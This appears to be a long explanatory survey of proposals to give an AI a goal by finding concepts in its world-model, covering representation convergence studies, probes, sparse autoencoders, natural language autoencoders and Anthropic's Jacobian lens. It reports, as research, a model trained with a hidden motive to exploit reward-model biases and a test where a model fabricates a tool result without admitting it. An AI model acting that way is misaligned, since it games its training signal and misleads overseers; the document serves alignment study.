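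The study compared 204 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model. The correction reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and one measure of overall similarity from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation with the overlap between lists of neighbours stayed near 0.85. The networks represented the same items as similar, but did not place them the same distance apart.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that this agreement extends beyond near neighbours. They joined all 1,024 items in each network into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then checked which links each pair of networks shared. All 204 pairs agreed more than chance would predict. They then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed. At a setting where a 1% difference removes nearly two thirds of a link's weight,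 less than 6% of the original agreement remained. Such a strict test would lower almost any score, but it also weakened the tendency of more capable models to agree better.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. In a collection of 1,024 items, two networks may agree that two cars are similar because there are few other cars to choose from. In a larger collection, the vision model might pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues searched for neighbours of the original 1,024 items among as many as 15 million others. The average overlap between the two models' lists of ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or from more than one shared neighbour per list to less than a tenth of one. Agreement between two vision models, or between two language models,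 held up under the same test. Vision and language models still agreed about broad categories, but neither stronger language models nor richer captions made them agree on finer details.

This matters for the diamond example because a good fake would be one of a diamond's nearest neighbours. An AI could agree with people about broad categories and still count fakes as diamonds. Still, the test compares networks that learned from different kinds of data, and an AI that learns from both pictures and text may agree with people more closely than these networks agree with each other.

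Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the utility-maximiser design. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, they trained small world-models to predict the results of actions in five simulated tasks. The predictors shared a basic design, but each took its input from a different vision network. Those with transformer-based vision networks became more alike as they learned to predict, even though the vision networks had been trained in different ways. A predictor that used ResNet, an older kind of vision network, stayed different. The researchers also checked that the predictors were not simply copying similarities between the vision networks.

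They then joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, using small trained adapters. A planner used the combined predictor in two navigation tasks. The table gives the planner's success rates.

| First three layers | Last three layers | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
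| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

In PointMaze, one model could use much of what another had learned. Transfer was harder in Wall, where the MAE model succeeded on its own in more than half of its attempts, but combinations that began with its layers almost always failed. Li and colleagues attribute these failures to the MAE model being the weakest planner of the three on that task. Even the successes show only that a simple adapter can carry useful information from one model to the other, not that both models contain a variable for, say, the position of the wall.

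Together, these experiments suggest that broad concepts are probably shared, but leave it doubtful that fine distinctions are. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that researchers do not agree on what the networks are converging to. It may partly be human categories, since most vision and language models learn from photographs that people chose to take and text that people chose to write. The models could therefore share these categories even if the natural abstraction hypothesis were false.

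That would be nearly as good for the proposal, as long as AGI learns mostly from such data. It would be less reassuring if later systems learned mainly from their own experiments and simulations. However, one explanation of convergence, which *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) calls the multitask hypothesis, suggests that convergence should survive that change. According to this hypothesis, fewer representations can support many tasks than can support one, so a system that performs more tasks, as an AGI would, has fewer representations to choose from.

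### Concepts that depend on the mind

A commenter on *The Plan* accepted that natural abstractions exist, except for concepts that depend on how a particular mind works. Love, humour and probably consciousness may be much less natural concepts for an AI than for humans. Designers could specify a goal of making diamonds without these concepts, but could hardly specify human flourishing without them.

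One answer, from Ruthenis, is that an AI that deals with people has to learn much of their psychology. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* uses the example of a pawn in chess. Nobody would group certain pieces of wood as pawns without having the game in mind, but an AI that has to predict chess players does better if it has the concept. Similarly, it could learn what people find funny even if it finds nothing funny itself.

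That doesn't fully answer the commenter, who was also worried about new cases. What people come to value as they learn and reflect may depend on the kind of minds they have. An AI's concept of love could match ours in every case so far and differ from it in a future unlike anything in its training. The commenter thought designers would instead have to refer to what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer, an idea known as coherent extrapolated volition. The commenter doubted that an AI would learn this concept without being taught it, or that anyone could direct an AI's planning towards it.

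The commenter allowed an exception for an AI with a humanlike mind, which Byrnes's research aims at. Another commenter replied that such a mind would make the AI more likely to have our concepts, but would not make it easier for people to point at them. Brain scans suggest that similar minds represent the world in similar ways. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) recovers a shared space from different people's brain activity without matching up the images they saw. But people share both a world and a kind of brain, so this doesn't tell us how much of the similarity comes from the world alone.

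An AI's scientific concepts may also diverge from ours because better ones exist. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* observes that we have new representations of fundamental physics compared with the ancient Greeks, but "not so much for dogs". It predicts that an advanced AI will invent its own mathematics and physics, and many special-purpose concepts for activities nobody has thought of. It is more optimistic that the AI will share our concepts of ordinary objects, including particular people and diamonds. There may be no better way to pick out dogs reliably than by the features people use. If so, the AI could keep a usable concept of a diamond even if its theory of what diamonds are made of became incomprehensible to us, although a big enough change in that theory might also alter the concept.

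### Several diamonds in one model

A commenter on Ruthenis's essay warned that an AI might also have several concepts that each roughly match one of ours. For diamonds, one variable might track a particular stone, another any crystal of carbon with the right structure, and a third whatever a jeweller would accept as a diamond. All three would give the same result in an ordinary vault, but they would differ if a thief swapped the stone for another real diamond, or for a fake that no jeweller could detect. The designers might therefore choose the wrong variable even if it passes all their tests.

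The translation theorem helps a little. If two variables are both exact natural latents between the same two parts of the world, each determines the other, so it doesn't matter which one the designers choose. But the theorem takes the division into parts as given, and a different division can produce a different natural latent. The division matters even in simple examples. No one can tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "dog" can be redundant only between much larger pieces of the world.

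The allowance for approximation also admits concepts that nearly match the intended one. Suppose two yes-or-no concepts disagree in one case out of 1,000. Knowing one then leaves at most about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the other, less than a tenth of the 0.12 bits in the coin example. A translation could therefore do very well by the theorem's measure and still fail in the one case where the vault contains a perfect fake. Such exceptions barely affect an average over ordinary cases, but a planner that searches for unusual ways to score well may seek them out.

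### Is the theory too simple?

Several commenters on *The Plan* thought Wentworth and Lorell were generalising from too few examples. One complained that they treated a particular object, such as one tree, and a category, such as trees in general, as the same sort of thing. Another thought they understood "some extremely toy cases a bit better", and compared the search for a formula for good concepts to the search for a formula for a strong economy. Good concepts and strong economies probably each involve very many ideas.

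Another objection is that our concepts may be simple because our minds are limited, rather than because the world is simple. Wentworth and Lorell ask why engineers and scientists so often draw the world as a few boxes joined by lines, and a commenter suggested that people cannot keep track of more. Nobody can explain intuitively why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C. We can only measure the freezing point or simulate the molecules, and a diagram of the full explanation would have too many arrows for anyone to follow. A more capable mind might not need to simplify so much, and its concepts could have many more parts than ours.

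Someone else replied that rules of thumb and data on other molecules might roughly explain why methanol freezes at about −98°C and not −108°C. That seems a fair compromise, since short summaries may be enough for rough questions even when exact answers need enormous detail. An AI that could work out methanol's freezing point from its molecules would still have to answer rough questions, such as where the bottle is and whether anyone is about to drink from it.

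The criticism is strongest against the hope for a general theory that would identify every human concept in any AI. tailcalled's version of the proposal needs much less, since designers could study a few concepts one at a time. But without a good theory, which might have guaranteed that they had found the right variable, they would have to rely on tests.

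## How well can concepts be found in today's models?

The proposal needs a representation that stands for the target concept and nothing else, does so in every situation the AI may meet, and contributes to the AI's predictions. A variable for diamonds is little use if it also responds to cut glass, works only in well-lit vaults, or could be removed without changing the predictions. Researchers have several methods of looking for such a representation, but they have not shown that any of them finds one that meets all three requirements, even for simple concepts. The methods of 2026 are still much more capable than those available to tailcalled and Byrnes in 2022.

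### Probes and interventions

A network processes its input in stages called layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe is a formula that estimates some fact about the world from those numbers. Researchers record the activations for many examples in which they already know the fact, such as the position of a ball, and fit a weight to each number:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

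Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights, $b$ a constant and $\hat{y}$ the estimate. The researchers then test the probe on examples they held back from training. The usual score, $R^2$, is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for always guessing the average. Even a score of 0.85 leaves a typical error about 39% as large as the quantity's ordinary spread, since $\sqrt{1 - 0.85} \approx 0.39$.

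A good probe score shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers shift the activations along the direction given by the probe's weights, let the network finish its calculation, and check whether the output changes as it should if the concept had changed.

The best-known early case is a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. In 2023 researchers reported that probes could recover the position of the pieces from its activations, although its training data contained only lists of moves. When they altered the activations to flip a piece, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Later work found that linear probes did much better when trained to detect whether a square belonged to the player about to move, rather than to black or white. The network's concept differed slightly from the obvious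 human one, and people had to guess the difference before they could read the concept easily.

### Two game simulators

An Othello network predicts moves in a transcript, so it is quite different from a world-model that a planner could use. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Zhang (2026) studied two systems that are more like one, IRIS and DIAMOND. Both learn to simulate Atari video games by predicting what the screen will show next. IRIS compresses each picture into 16 symbols and predicts the symbols that follow with a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. DIAMOND produces each picture by removing noise in steps.

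Zhang took 10,000 frames from each of two games, Breakout and Pong, and read the true positions from the games' memory. In Breakout the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks, and Pong is a simple form of table tennis. The table gives the best linear probe's $R^2$ for Breakout. The last column is a control in which the probe received the picture instead of the simulator's activations.

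| Fact | IRIS | DIAMOND | Picture alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | 0.85 | 0.81 | −1.31 |
| Ball, vertical position | 0.58 | 0.57 | −0.48 |
| Paddle position | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Score | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

We learn nothing about the simulators from the near-perfect results for the paddle and the game score, because a probe can read both straight from the picture. For the ball's position, a probe on the picture did worse than guessing the average, so the simulators had computed something about the ball and represented it in a simpler form. This representation was not very precise, since a probe score of 0.58 leaves an error about 65% as large as the usual spread in the ball's vertical position. In Pong, which has no bricks to complicate the task, the probe scores for the ball were at least 0.95.

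Most of what the probes found in IRIS came from its compression stage, where the score for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout was already 0.83. The transformer, which does the predicting, added only 0.02. Zhang suggests that the compression stage records where things are and the transformer handles how they move, but probes that look at a single frame cannot properly test this.

Zhang intervened by shifting IRIS's activations in Breakout along the probes' directions. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96, and the paddle direction had about 16 times the effect of the ball directions. Zhang concludes that the simulator uses these directions. I would be more cautious, because a larger shift in almost any direction should change a network's predictions more.

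The study measured how much the predictions changed, but it did not test whether the predicted ball moved left when the shift should have moved it left, which is the kind of evidence needed for planning.

Such tests are laborious because most interpretability software is built for language models, which have no actions and no imagined futures. In *One Lens, Many Worlds*, Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026) offer shared software for several families of world-model. It lets researchers overwrite an activation partway through a recorded sequence and see what future the model then predicts, which is close to the missing test. The team has so far demonstrated the full set of analyses only on I-JEPA, an image model that takes no actions.

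### Good predictions without the expected concept

Zhang knew what to look for, because a ball has a position whether or not a network represents it well. In more complex worlds, a network may predict accurately without using the concept people have in mind.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found something similar in a network that predicts planetary orbits. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences, and its predictions for new solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. A physicist would explain those orbits by gravitational force, which is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun and $r$ is the distance between them. If the network already used something equivalent, a little more training should have been enough for it to output the force.

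It wasn't. After training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. They got a different formula for each of five samples. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. When they applied the same search to a model given the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

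Vafa and colleagues also took a network that predicted Othello moves and trained it further to draw the board. It often drew a wrong board that allowed exactly the right moves. Two different boards can have the same legal moves, and training a network to predict moves does little to make it distinguish them, even though the difference might matter a great deal to a person. Similarly, an AI could fail to distinguish a diamond from a good fake if nothing in its training depended on the difference.

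These tests measure only behaviour. *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* argues that failing one does not show that a network lacks a robust world-model, unless the testers can also argue that they have drawn out everything it can do. Looking inside the network might reveal a concept that the further training failed to draw out.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) did look inside the network, and traced part of the failure to how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead trained networks on ordinary coordinates with some noise added, and varied how many past positions each network received. The table gives approximate $R^2$ scores for probes.

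| Past positions visible | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given only two positions learned to represent the force, as Newton would have, while one given 100 learned to represent the ellipse, as Kepler would have, and continued the curve. The networks given more positions predicted better, so a developer who wanted only the best predictor would end up with one that represents ellipses.

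A probe for force still scores about 0.9 in the network that represents ellipses so well. Somebody looking only for force could easily think they had found it, and might then tie a goal to a quantity the network barely uses. Liu and colleagues only used probes and did not intervene on the networks, so we don't know how much either network depended on each quantity. They also point out that people must know what they are looking for before they can probe for it.

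### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders were meant to list a network's concepts without anyone having to name them first. They rest on the idea that a network can represent many more concepts than it has numbers in a layer, as long as only a few concepts are active at once. Each number is then involved in representing many concepts, so reading the numbers one at a time doesn't show which concepts are active.

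The autoencoder is a small extra network. It turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f$, with one entry for each "feature", and then tries to rebuild $x$ by adding together a fixed direction for each active feature. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - W_d f \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1, \qquad f = \sigma(W_e x + b)$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation, and the second is the total activity of the features, weighted by $\lambda$. $W_e$ holds the weights that produce the features, $W_d$ holds the weights that rebuild the activation, $b$ is a list of constants, and $\sigma$ sets weak features to zero. The activity penalty pushes the autoencoder to rebuild each activation from a few features. A person or a language model then labels each feature after reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

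In 2023 and 2024 many researchers hoped that this would yield something like a dictionary of a model's concepts. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude language models. When its researchers amplified that feature, the model mentioned the bridge in answer after answer. If every concept had an entry like that, researchers could have simply looked up tailcalled's small set of commonsense variables.

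The dictionary proved less dependable than that. Many features were hard to label, autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts learned partly different features, and simple probes often detected a chosen concept as well or better. This is less surprising given that autoencoders are trained to rebuild activations from a few features at a time, and nothing in the training objective rewards matching human concepts. Researchers still use the method, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls it valuable. But its output needs a good deal of interpretation, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says of tools of this sort.

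An experiment in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go missing. An AI agent with various tools had to work out why a version of Claude behaved as it did. The researchers' colleagues had deliberately trained this model to have a hidden motive. It exploited supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly scored such recipes higher.

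Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the agent in any version of the test. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting the scorer's biases, the idea that linked the odd behaviours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had trained them on general text, whereas agents in earlier work succeeded with an autoencoder whose training data included the documents that gave the model its motive. The concept of human flourishing is probably more like the missing idea than like chocolate, so it may also be hard to find with sparse autoencoders.

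### Translating activations into English

Agents did better with the paper's new tool, the natural language autoencoder. It also compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a passage of English. One language model, the verbaliser, takes a single activation and writes a description of it. Another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the model being studied.

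The researchers first train the pair on summaries of the text that produced each activation, so that the verbaliser starts out writing sensible English. They then reward the verbaliser for descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation accurately. They measure the share of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy. The pair usually scores between 0.3 and 0.4 after training on the summaries and reaches 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

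The descriptions can reveal things nobody thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before anything in the conversation justified this. The researchers went looking and found training examples in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

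Editing the text can also change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description at the end of the line mentioned a coming rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This redirected the rhyme about half the time, though some of the resulting lines were strange. A similar edit changed a "reward" for even numbers into a "penalty", and the model gave more odd numbers, but the behaviour was fragile and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

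Many of the claims in the descriptions were false, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. For example, when the model read a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about details, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring words was more likely to be true. All these checks compare claims with the text the model was reading, so nobody can use them to check claims about what the model was "thinking".

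Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training objective itself is at fault. Accurate rebuilding shows that a description identifies an activation, but the description may still be wrong. Suppose the verbaliser always wrote "emerald" when the activation stood for a diamond. The reconstructor would learn to turn "emerald" back into the diamond activation, and the pair would score perfectly.

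Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling them and translating them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with the altered descriptions, which is good evidence against codes hidden in the choice or order of words. These tests would not catch the emerald, because it would still be in the description after translation.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to improve the method by rewarding a description for capturing the whole range of activations that would fit it, rather than one best guess. On three families of open models, this kept the gains in useful information while limiting the growth of false claims. Progress is difficult to measure. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test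 in which a broken tool prevents a model from completing a clerical task, and the model invents a result without admitting it. The researchers check whether the descriptions reveal the invention, but the outcome depended so heavily on the random seed that they did not use this test to compare versions of the method.

A utility maximiser also needs a number it can calculate for every outcome it imagines, but this method produces a paragraph of several hundred words or word-pieces for each activation. Somebody could search the paragraphs for "diamond", but this would be slow, and any mistakes in the paragraphs would affect the results. The descriptions are more useful for suggesting where a concept might be than as the variable in a goal.

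### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a less compute-intensive method called the Jacobian lens. This method does supply a direction for each concept that has a one-word name. For every word in a model's vocabulary, it finds the activation pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that word later.

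Suppose you nudge the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ while the model is reading one word. The nudge carries through the remaining layers and slightly changes the final activations, both at that word and at later ones. A table of derivatives, called a Jacobian, records how much each final number changes for each number you nudge. The researchers average this table over positions and over 1,000 passages of text:

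$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $t$ is the position of the nudge and $t'$ the position where they measure its effect. In any one passage, a pattern might lead to a word for some peculiar local reason, and averaging leaves the general tendency. To read an activation, they multiply it by the averaged table and then apply the model's own final step, $W_U$, which converts activations into a score for every word:

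$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

"Norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The lens's reading is the list of highest-scoring words. While Claude processes "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

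The researchers could also swap one concept for another. Each word has its own direction, $v$, at each layer. They measure how much of two words' directions an activation contains and exchange the amounts. If it contains 3 units of "France" and 0.5 of "China", the new activation is

$$h' = h - 2.5\,v_{\text{France}} + 2.5\,v_{\text{China}}$$

and everything outside those two directions stays as it was. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 questions with an unspoken middle step like this one, the swap produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

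The researchers also tested whether the "spider" direction contains a little of "8", which would let the swap change the answer directly. They compared swapping the middle step with swapping the answer itself. Swaps of the middle step took effect earlier, typically by about 17% of the network's depth, as expected if the model identifies the animal before it computes the number of legs.

The France experiment is the closest to what the proposal needs. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that a single swap of "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and the yuan. Evidently, several different calculations used the same representation. This supports Ruthenis's idea of a shared format, and seems more favourable to it than the older Eiffel Tower editing experiments were.

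The swap worked less reliably over a wider range of concepts. The researchers tested countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each kind. The swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and doubling its strength raised this to 101. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Swaps tended to fail where the lens had barely detected the original concept.

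### How much of a concept the lens can read

The lens captures only a small part of what the model represents about a concept. The researchers recorded Claude's activations when someone asked it to "tell me about" a concept, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and found the mixture of 16 lens directions that came closest to the result. Across concepts, this mixture accounted for a median of 6–7% of the variance.

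Yet the readable part had most of the influence on what Claude said. In one test, the researchers asked Claude to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. They counted a swap as successful if the new item was among Claude's five most likely answers. In another test, they used questions with an unspoken middle step and required the new answer to be the most likely one. They isolated the concept by a different method in that test, and the readable part was typically 10–15% of the variance.

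| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Unspoken middle step |
|---|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The readable part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the readable part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

So a concept can occupy a large part of a model's activations while a small part of the concept has most of the effect on the model's output in these tasks. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to control a model through a few readable variables, but in other tasks the model bypasses the readable part.

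The researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for "French". Claude then answered that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when somebody had inserted a French sentence. Claude was plainly using information about the language in all four tasks, but in the last two it took that information from somewhere the researchers had not edited.

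The lens can miss a concept that a model has. In a related test, Claude broke lines of text at a consistent width, which requires keeping track of their length. The lens showed no numbers while Claude did this, and swapping the numbers had no effect. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the numbers appeared and swapping them changed the answer.

If a planner's predictions about the vault worked like Claude's continuation of the Spanish passage, designers could find a clear "diamond" direction, confirm that it controlled everything the planner said about diamonds, and still have the wrong variable. They would have to test the variable on the predictions the planner uses.

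A lens reading also doesn't pick out a single concept. After Claude had read the single word "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean" as well. Such a reading is a good guide to the subject but a poor way to tell a diamond from the things most like it. Natural language autoencoders are likewise better on themes than on details. The comparisons between vision and language models similarly showed agreement on broad categories but not on fine distinctions.

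One of the outside experts Anthropic invited to comment, an interpretability researcher, thought the paper gave strong evidence that language models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and found the swaps especially convincing. The reviewer considered the lens a crude approximation to that memory, which would miss some concepts and show others that were not there. Such errors should do more harm when people edit a model than when they only read it. The reviewer thought the lens was clearly useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour but less useful for confirming them.

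The reviewer's team also reproduced many of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model, using 25 passages instead of 1,000. Some whole Chinese phrases are single entries in Qwen's vocabulary, and the lens showed one meaning "what does it mean" when the model read an ambiguous sentence. English-language models may well have a similar concept, but the lens can only show concepts that match a single vocabulary entry. In some of the team's tests, swapping the middle step and swapping the answer worked about equally well, so the clear ordering found in Claude may not hold in every model.

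### From "France" to "human flourishing"

"France" suits these methods unusually well because it has three advantages that "human flourishing" lacks. It is a single entry in the vocabulary, it appears very often in training data, and anyone can check whether a swap has produced the right capital.

Phrase length is probably the easiest problem to solve. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) derives a direction for a longer phrase from its text alone, then measures how well an activation matches that direction compared with those of other candidate phrases. People still have to propose the candidates. This is less of a handicap for designers looking for the concept of human flourishing, who already know what they want to find, than for an auditor looking for unknown motives.

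The missing answer key is a more serious problem, because every test of reliability described here depends on somebody knowing the right answer. Suppose researchers find a direction for "flourishing" and swap it for "misery" while a model is describing a town. They can check that the description gets gloomier, but not whether the direction correctly ranks two unfamiliar ways of life, because people disagree about the ranking and no record settles it.

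A concept that governs what a model says is also different from one that tracks the state of the world. The lens finds patterns that make a model more likely to produce a word, and people use the word "flourishing" for gardens, businesses and criminal gangs. Researchers can find a wide range of concepts in language models, but mostly as things the models talk about. IRIS and DIAMOND have something closer to a planner's world-model, but the concepts researchers have found there are balls, paddles and scores.

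An AGI might combine the two, with a language model's range of concepts and a simulator's predictions of what actions do. Even then, if a swap works only 70% of the time, the variable is far from reliable enough to define a powerful planner's goal. A fairer test of the proposal would be to repeat the France experiment with a diamond in a simulated vault. Researchers would find the variable that represents the diamond, change it, and check that the predicted future changes to match, including when the stone is a fake.

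## How would a found concept be made into the AI's goal?

Even if researchers find a variable in an AI's world-model that tracks the diamond and does not respond to fakes, the designers still have to make the AI choose actions by their effect on that variable. They could try four main methods. They could change the goal of a search process the AI already has, train a new decision-maker on its world-model, or write a planner for that world-model by hand. If the AI learns roughly as a brain does, they could also raise the value it has learned to place on diamonds.

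### Changing the goal of an existing search

Wentworth proposed the simplest method, "Just Retarget the Search", in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). It assumes that the AI has the target concept and a retargetable search, meaning a general planning process whose goal can be replaced without changing the rest. A car's route planner works like this, since the same program finds the way to any address. Researchers would find the concept and the search process, then rewire the search to aim for the concept.

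If this worked, designers wouldn't have to hope that training had produced the right aim, as azsantosk worried they would with AIs trained as a single system. Choosing a good target would still be hard. Wentworth expected that designers would have to build the target out of the AI's own concepts, since the AI might not already have a single concept that matched it. He guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express this way than "human values".

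He also expected them to redo the rewiring many times during training, while the search was only partly formed, so that the AI would not become capable before they had corrected its goal. The interpretability tools would therefore have to be ready before training began and fast enough to keep up with it.

Wentworth did not think the bare recipe was robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He also thought an AI without retargetable search might not be very dangerous. That is only slightly reassuring, since an AI made of many specialised skills could still do a great deal of harm.

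### Keeping only the world-model

In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis suggested keeping only the world-model. Designers could then train a new policy, a learned rule for choosing actions, inside the world-model's simulations. The policy tries an action, the world-model predicts what follows, and the diamond variable supplies the reward. One commenter on the essay proposed a similar plan, in which the new policy would know only what it learned about the world from these simulations.

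This assumes that the world-model can be cleanly separated from the rest of the AI, and that people can read the diamond variable in simulated futures as well as in the present. The new policy would not inherit any of the old AI's goals, but it would also be trained, so azsantosk's worry applies to it too. If the diamond is safe in the simulations whenever the vault door is shut, the policy might learn to keep doors shut rather than to protect the diamond.

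Designers could avoid this by writing the planner themselves. The program would implement the expected-utility formula, taking probabilities from the world-model and scores from the diamond variable. Ruthenis thought general-purpose search might be fairly simple, because most of the knowledge it uses is in the world-model.

The formula is simple, but using it to find good plans is hard. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 3,000 years. A practical planner needs shortcuts, and nobody knows how to write ones good enough for planning in the whole world. One commenter asked Wentworth whether someone who could recognise general-purpose search in a piece of code would already be able to build an AGI.

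In 2022 three researchers whom Wentworth was mentoring worked out a design of this kind. They wanted to define the target mathematically, by having the AI infer one person's utility function from everything its world-model contained about that person. They began with a measure of how well a policy $\pi$ serves a utility function $U$:

$$g(\pi \mid U) = -\log_2 P_{\pi'}\big[\,\mathbb{E}\,U(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}\,U(\pi')\,\big]$$

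The probability is the chance that a random policy $\pi'$ would do at least as well. If one random policy in 1,024 would, $g$ is 10. They then gave each candidate utility function a weight:

$$P(U) \propto 2^{\,g(\pi \mid U)} \cdot 2^{-K(U)}$$

Here $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $U$. The first factor is larger for goals that the person's behaviour serves well, and the second is larger for simple goals. Suppose one candidate takes 20 bits to describe, and one random policy in 2¹⁵ would serve it as well as the person does. Its weight is 2⁻⁵. A second candidate fits the behaviour better, with only one random policy in 2²⁵ doing as well, but it takes 40 bits to describe, so its weight is 2⁻¹⁵. The simpler candidate is 1,024 times as probable.

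The formula helps only if the AI applies it to the right thing. A chess program has a much simpler goal than a person and pursues it very well, so a search of the world-model for capable agents might return the program instead of the person. The researchers therefore needed a way to pick out the person first, but they did not know how to locate any agent inside a neural network's world-model. They also worried that the shortcuts their planner learned might develop goals of their own. By the end, one of them expected the core of intelligence to be a search that forms inside a network trained as a whole. Designers would then again have to find that search and change its goal.

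### Raising the value of a concept

In 2022, Byrnes doubted that the interpretability work would be done in time, and in 2023 he set out his own plan. The plan is for an AGI that learns much as a human brain does over a lifetime. One part of the AGI produces thoughts, including plans, and another part assigns each thought a learned value. The AGI acts on the plans it values highly.

He compares the plan to what happens when someone hears their hero rave about the moon. They come to love the moon, so they also like moon posters and are appalled by a villain's scheme to blow it up. In his simplified model, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of the concepts in it:

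$$V(\text{thought}) \approx \sum_i w_i\, v_i$$

Each $v_i$ is the value of one concept, and $w_i$ is how large a part that concept plays in the thought. Suppose designers set the value of "human flourishing" to 10 and every other concept to 0. The thought "recharge my battery" then scores 0, but "recharge my battery so that I can help people flourish" scores 3 if flourishing makes up 0.3 of the thought, so the AI recharges.

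Byrnes doubts that a real agent could trace every task back to its final purpose like this. He would let the AI's old values fade while its learning process attached some value to whatever proved useful for flourishing. He admits that the AI might later decide it cared more about one of those useful things than about flourishing.

To find the concept, researchers could show the AI videos and record which neurons are active when somebody says "human flourishing". But those neurons might represent a person saying the words, or a person saying them in a video. An AI that valued either of those might try to fill the world with recordings of the phrase. Byrnes would therefore treat the neurons only as candidates, and study when else they are active and what they connect to before editing anything. The AI must also understand that the world is real and videos are not, which might take some training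 in a robot body.

This way of finding a concept works less well for "I am being helpful and accepting correction". Researchers would have to catch the AI being sincerely helpful, and they could not tell from its behaviour whether it was pretending. This is one reason Byrnes used flourishing as his example.

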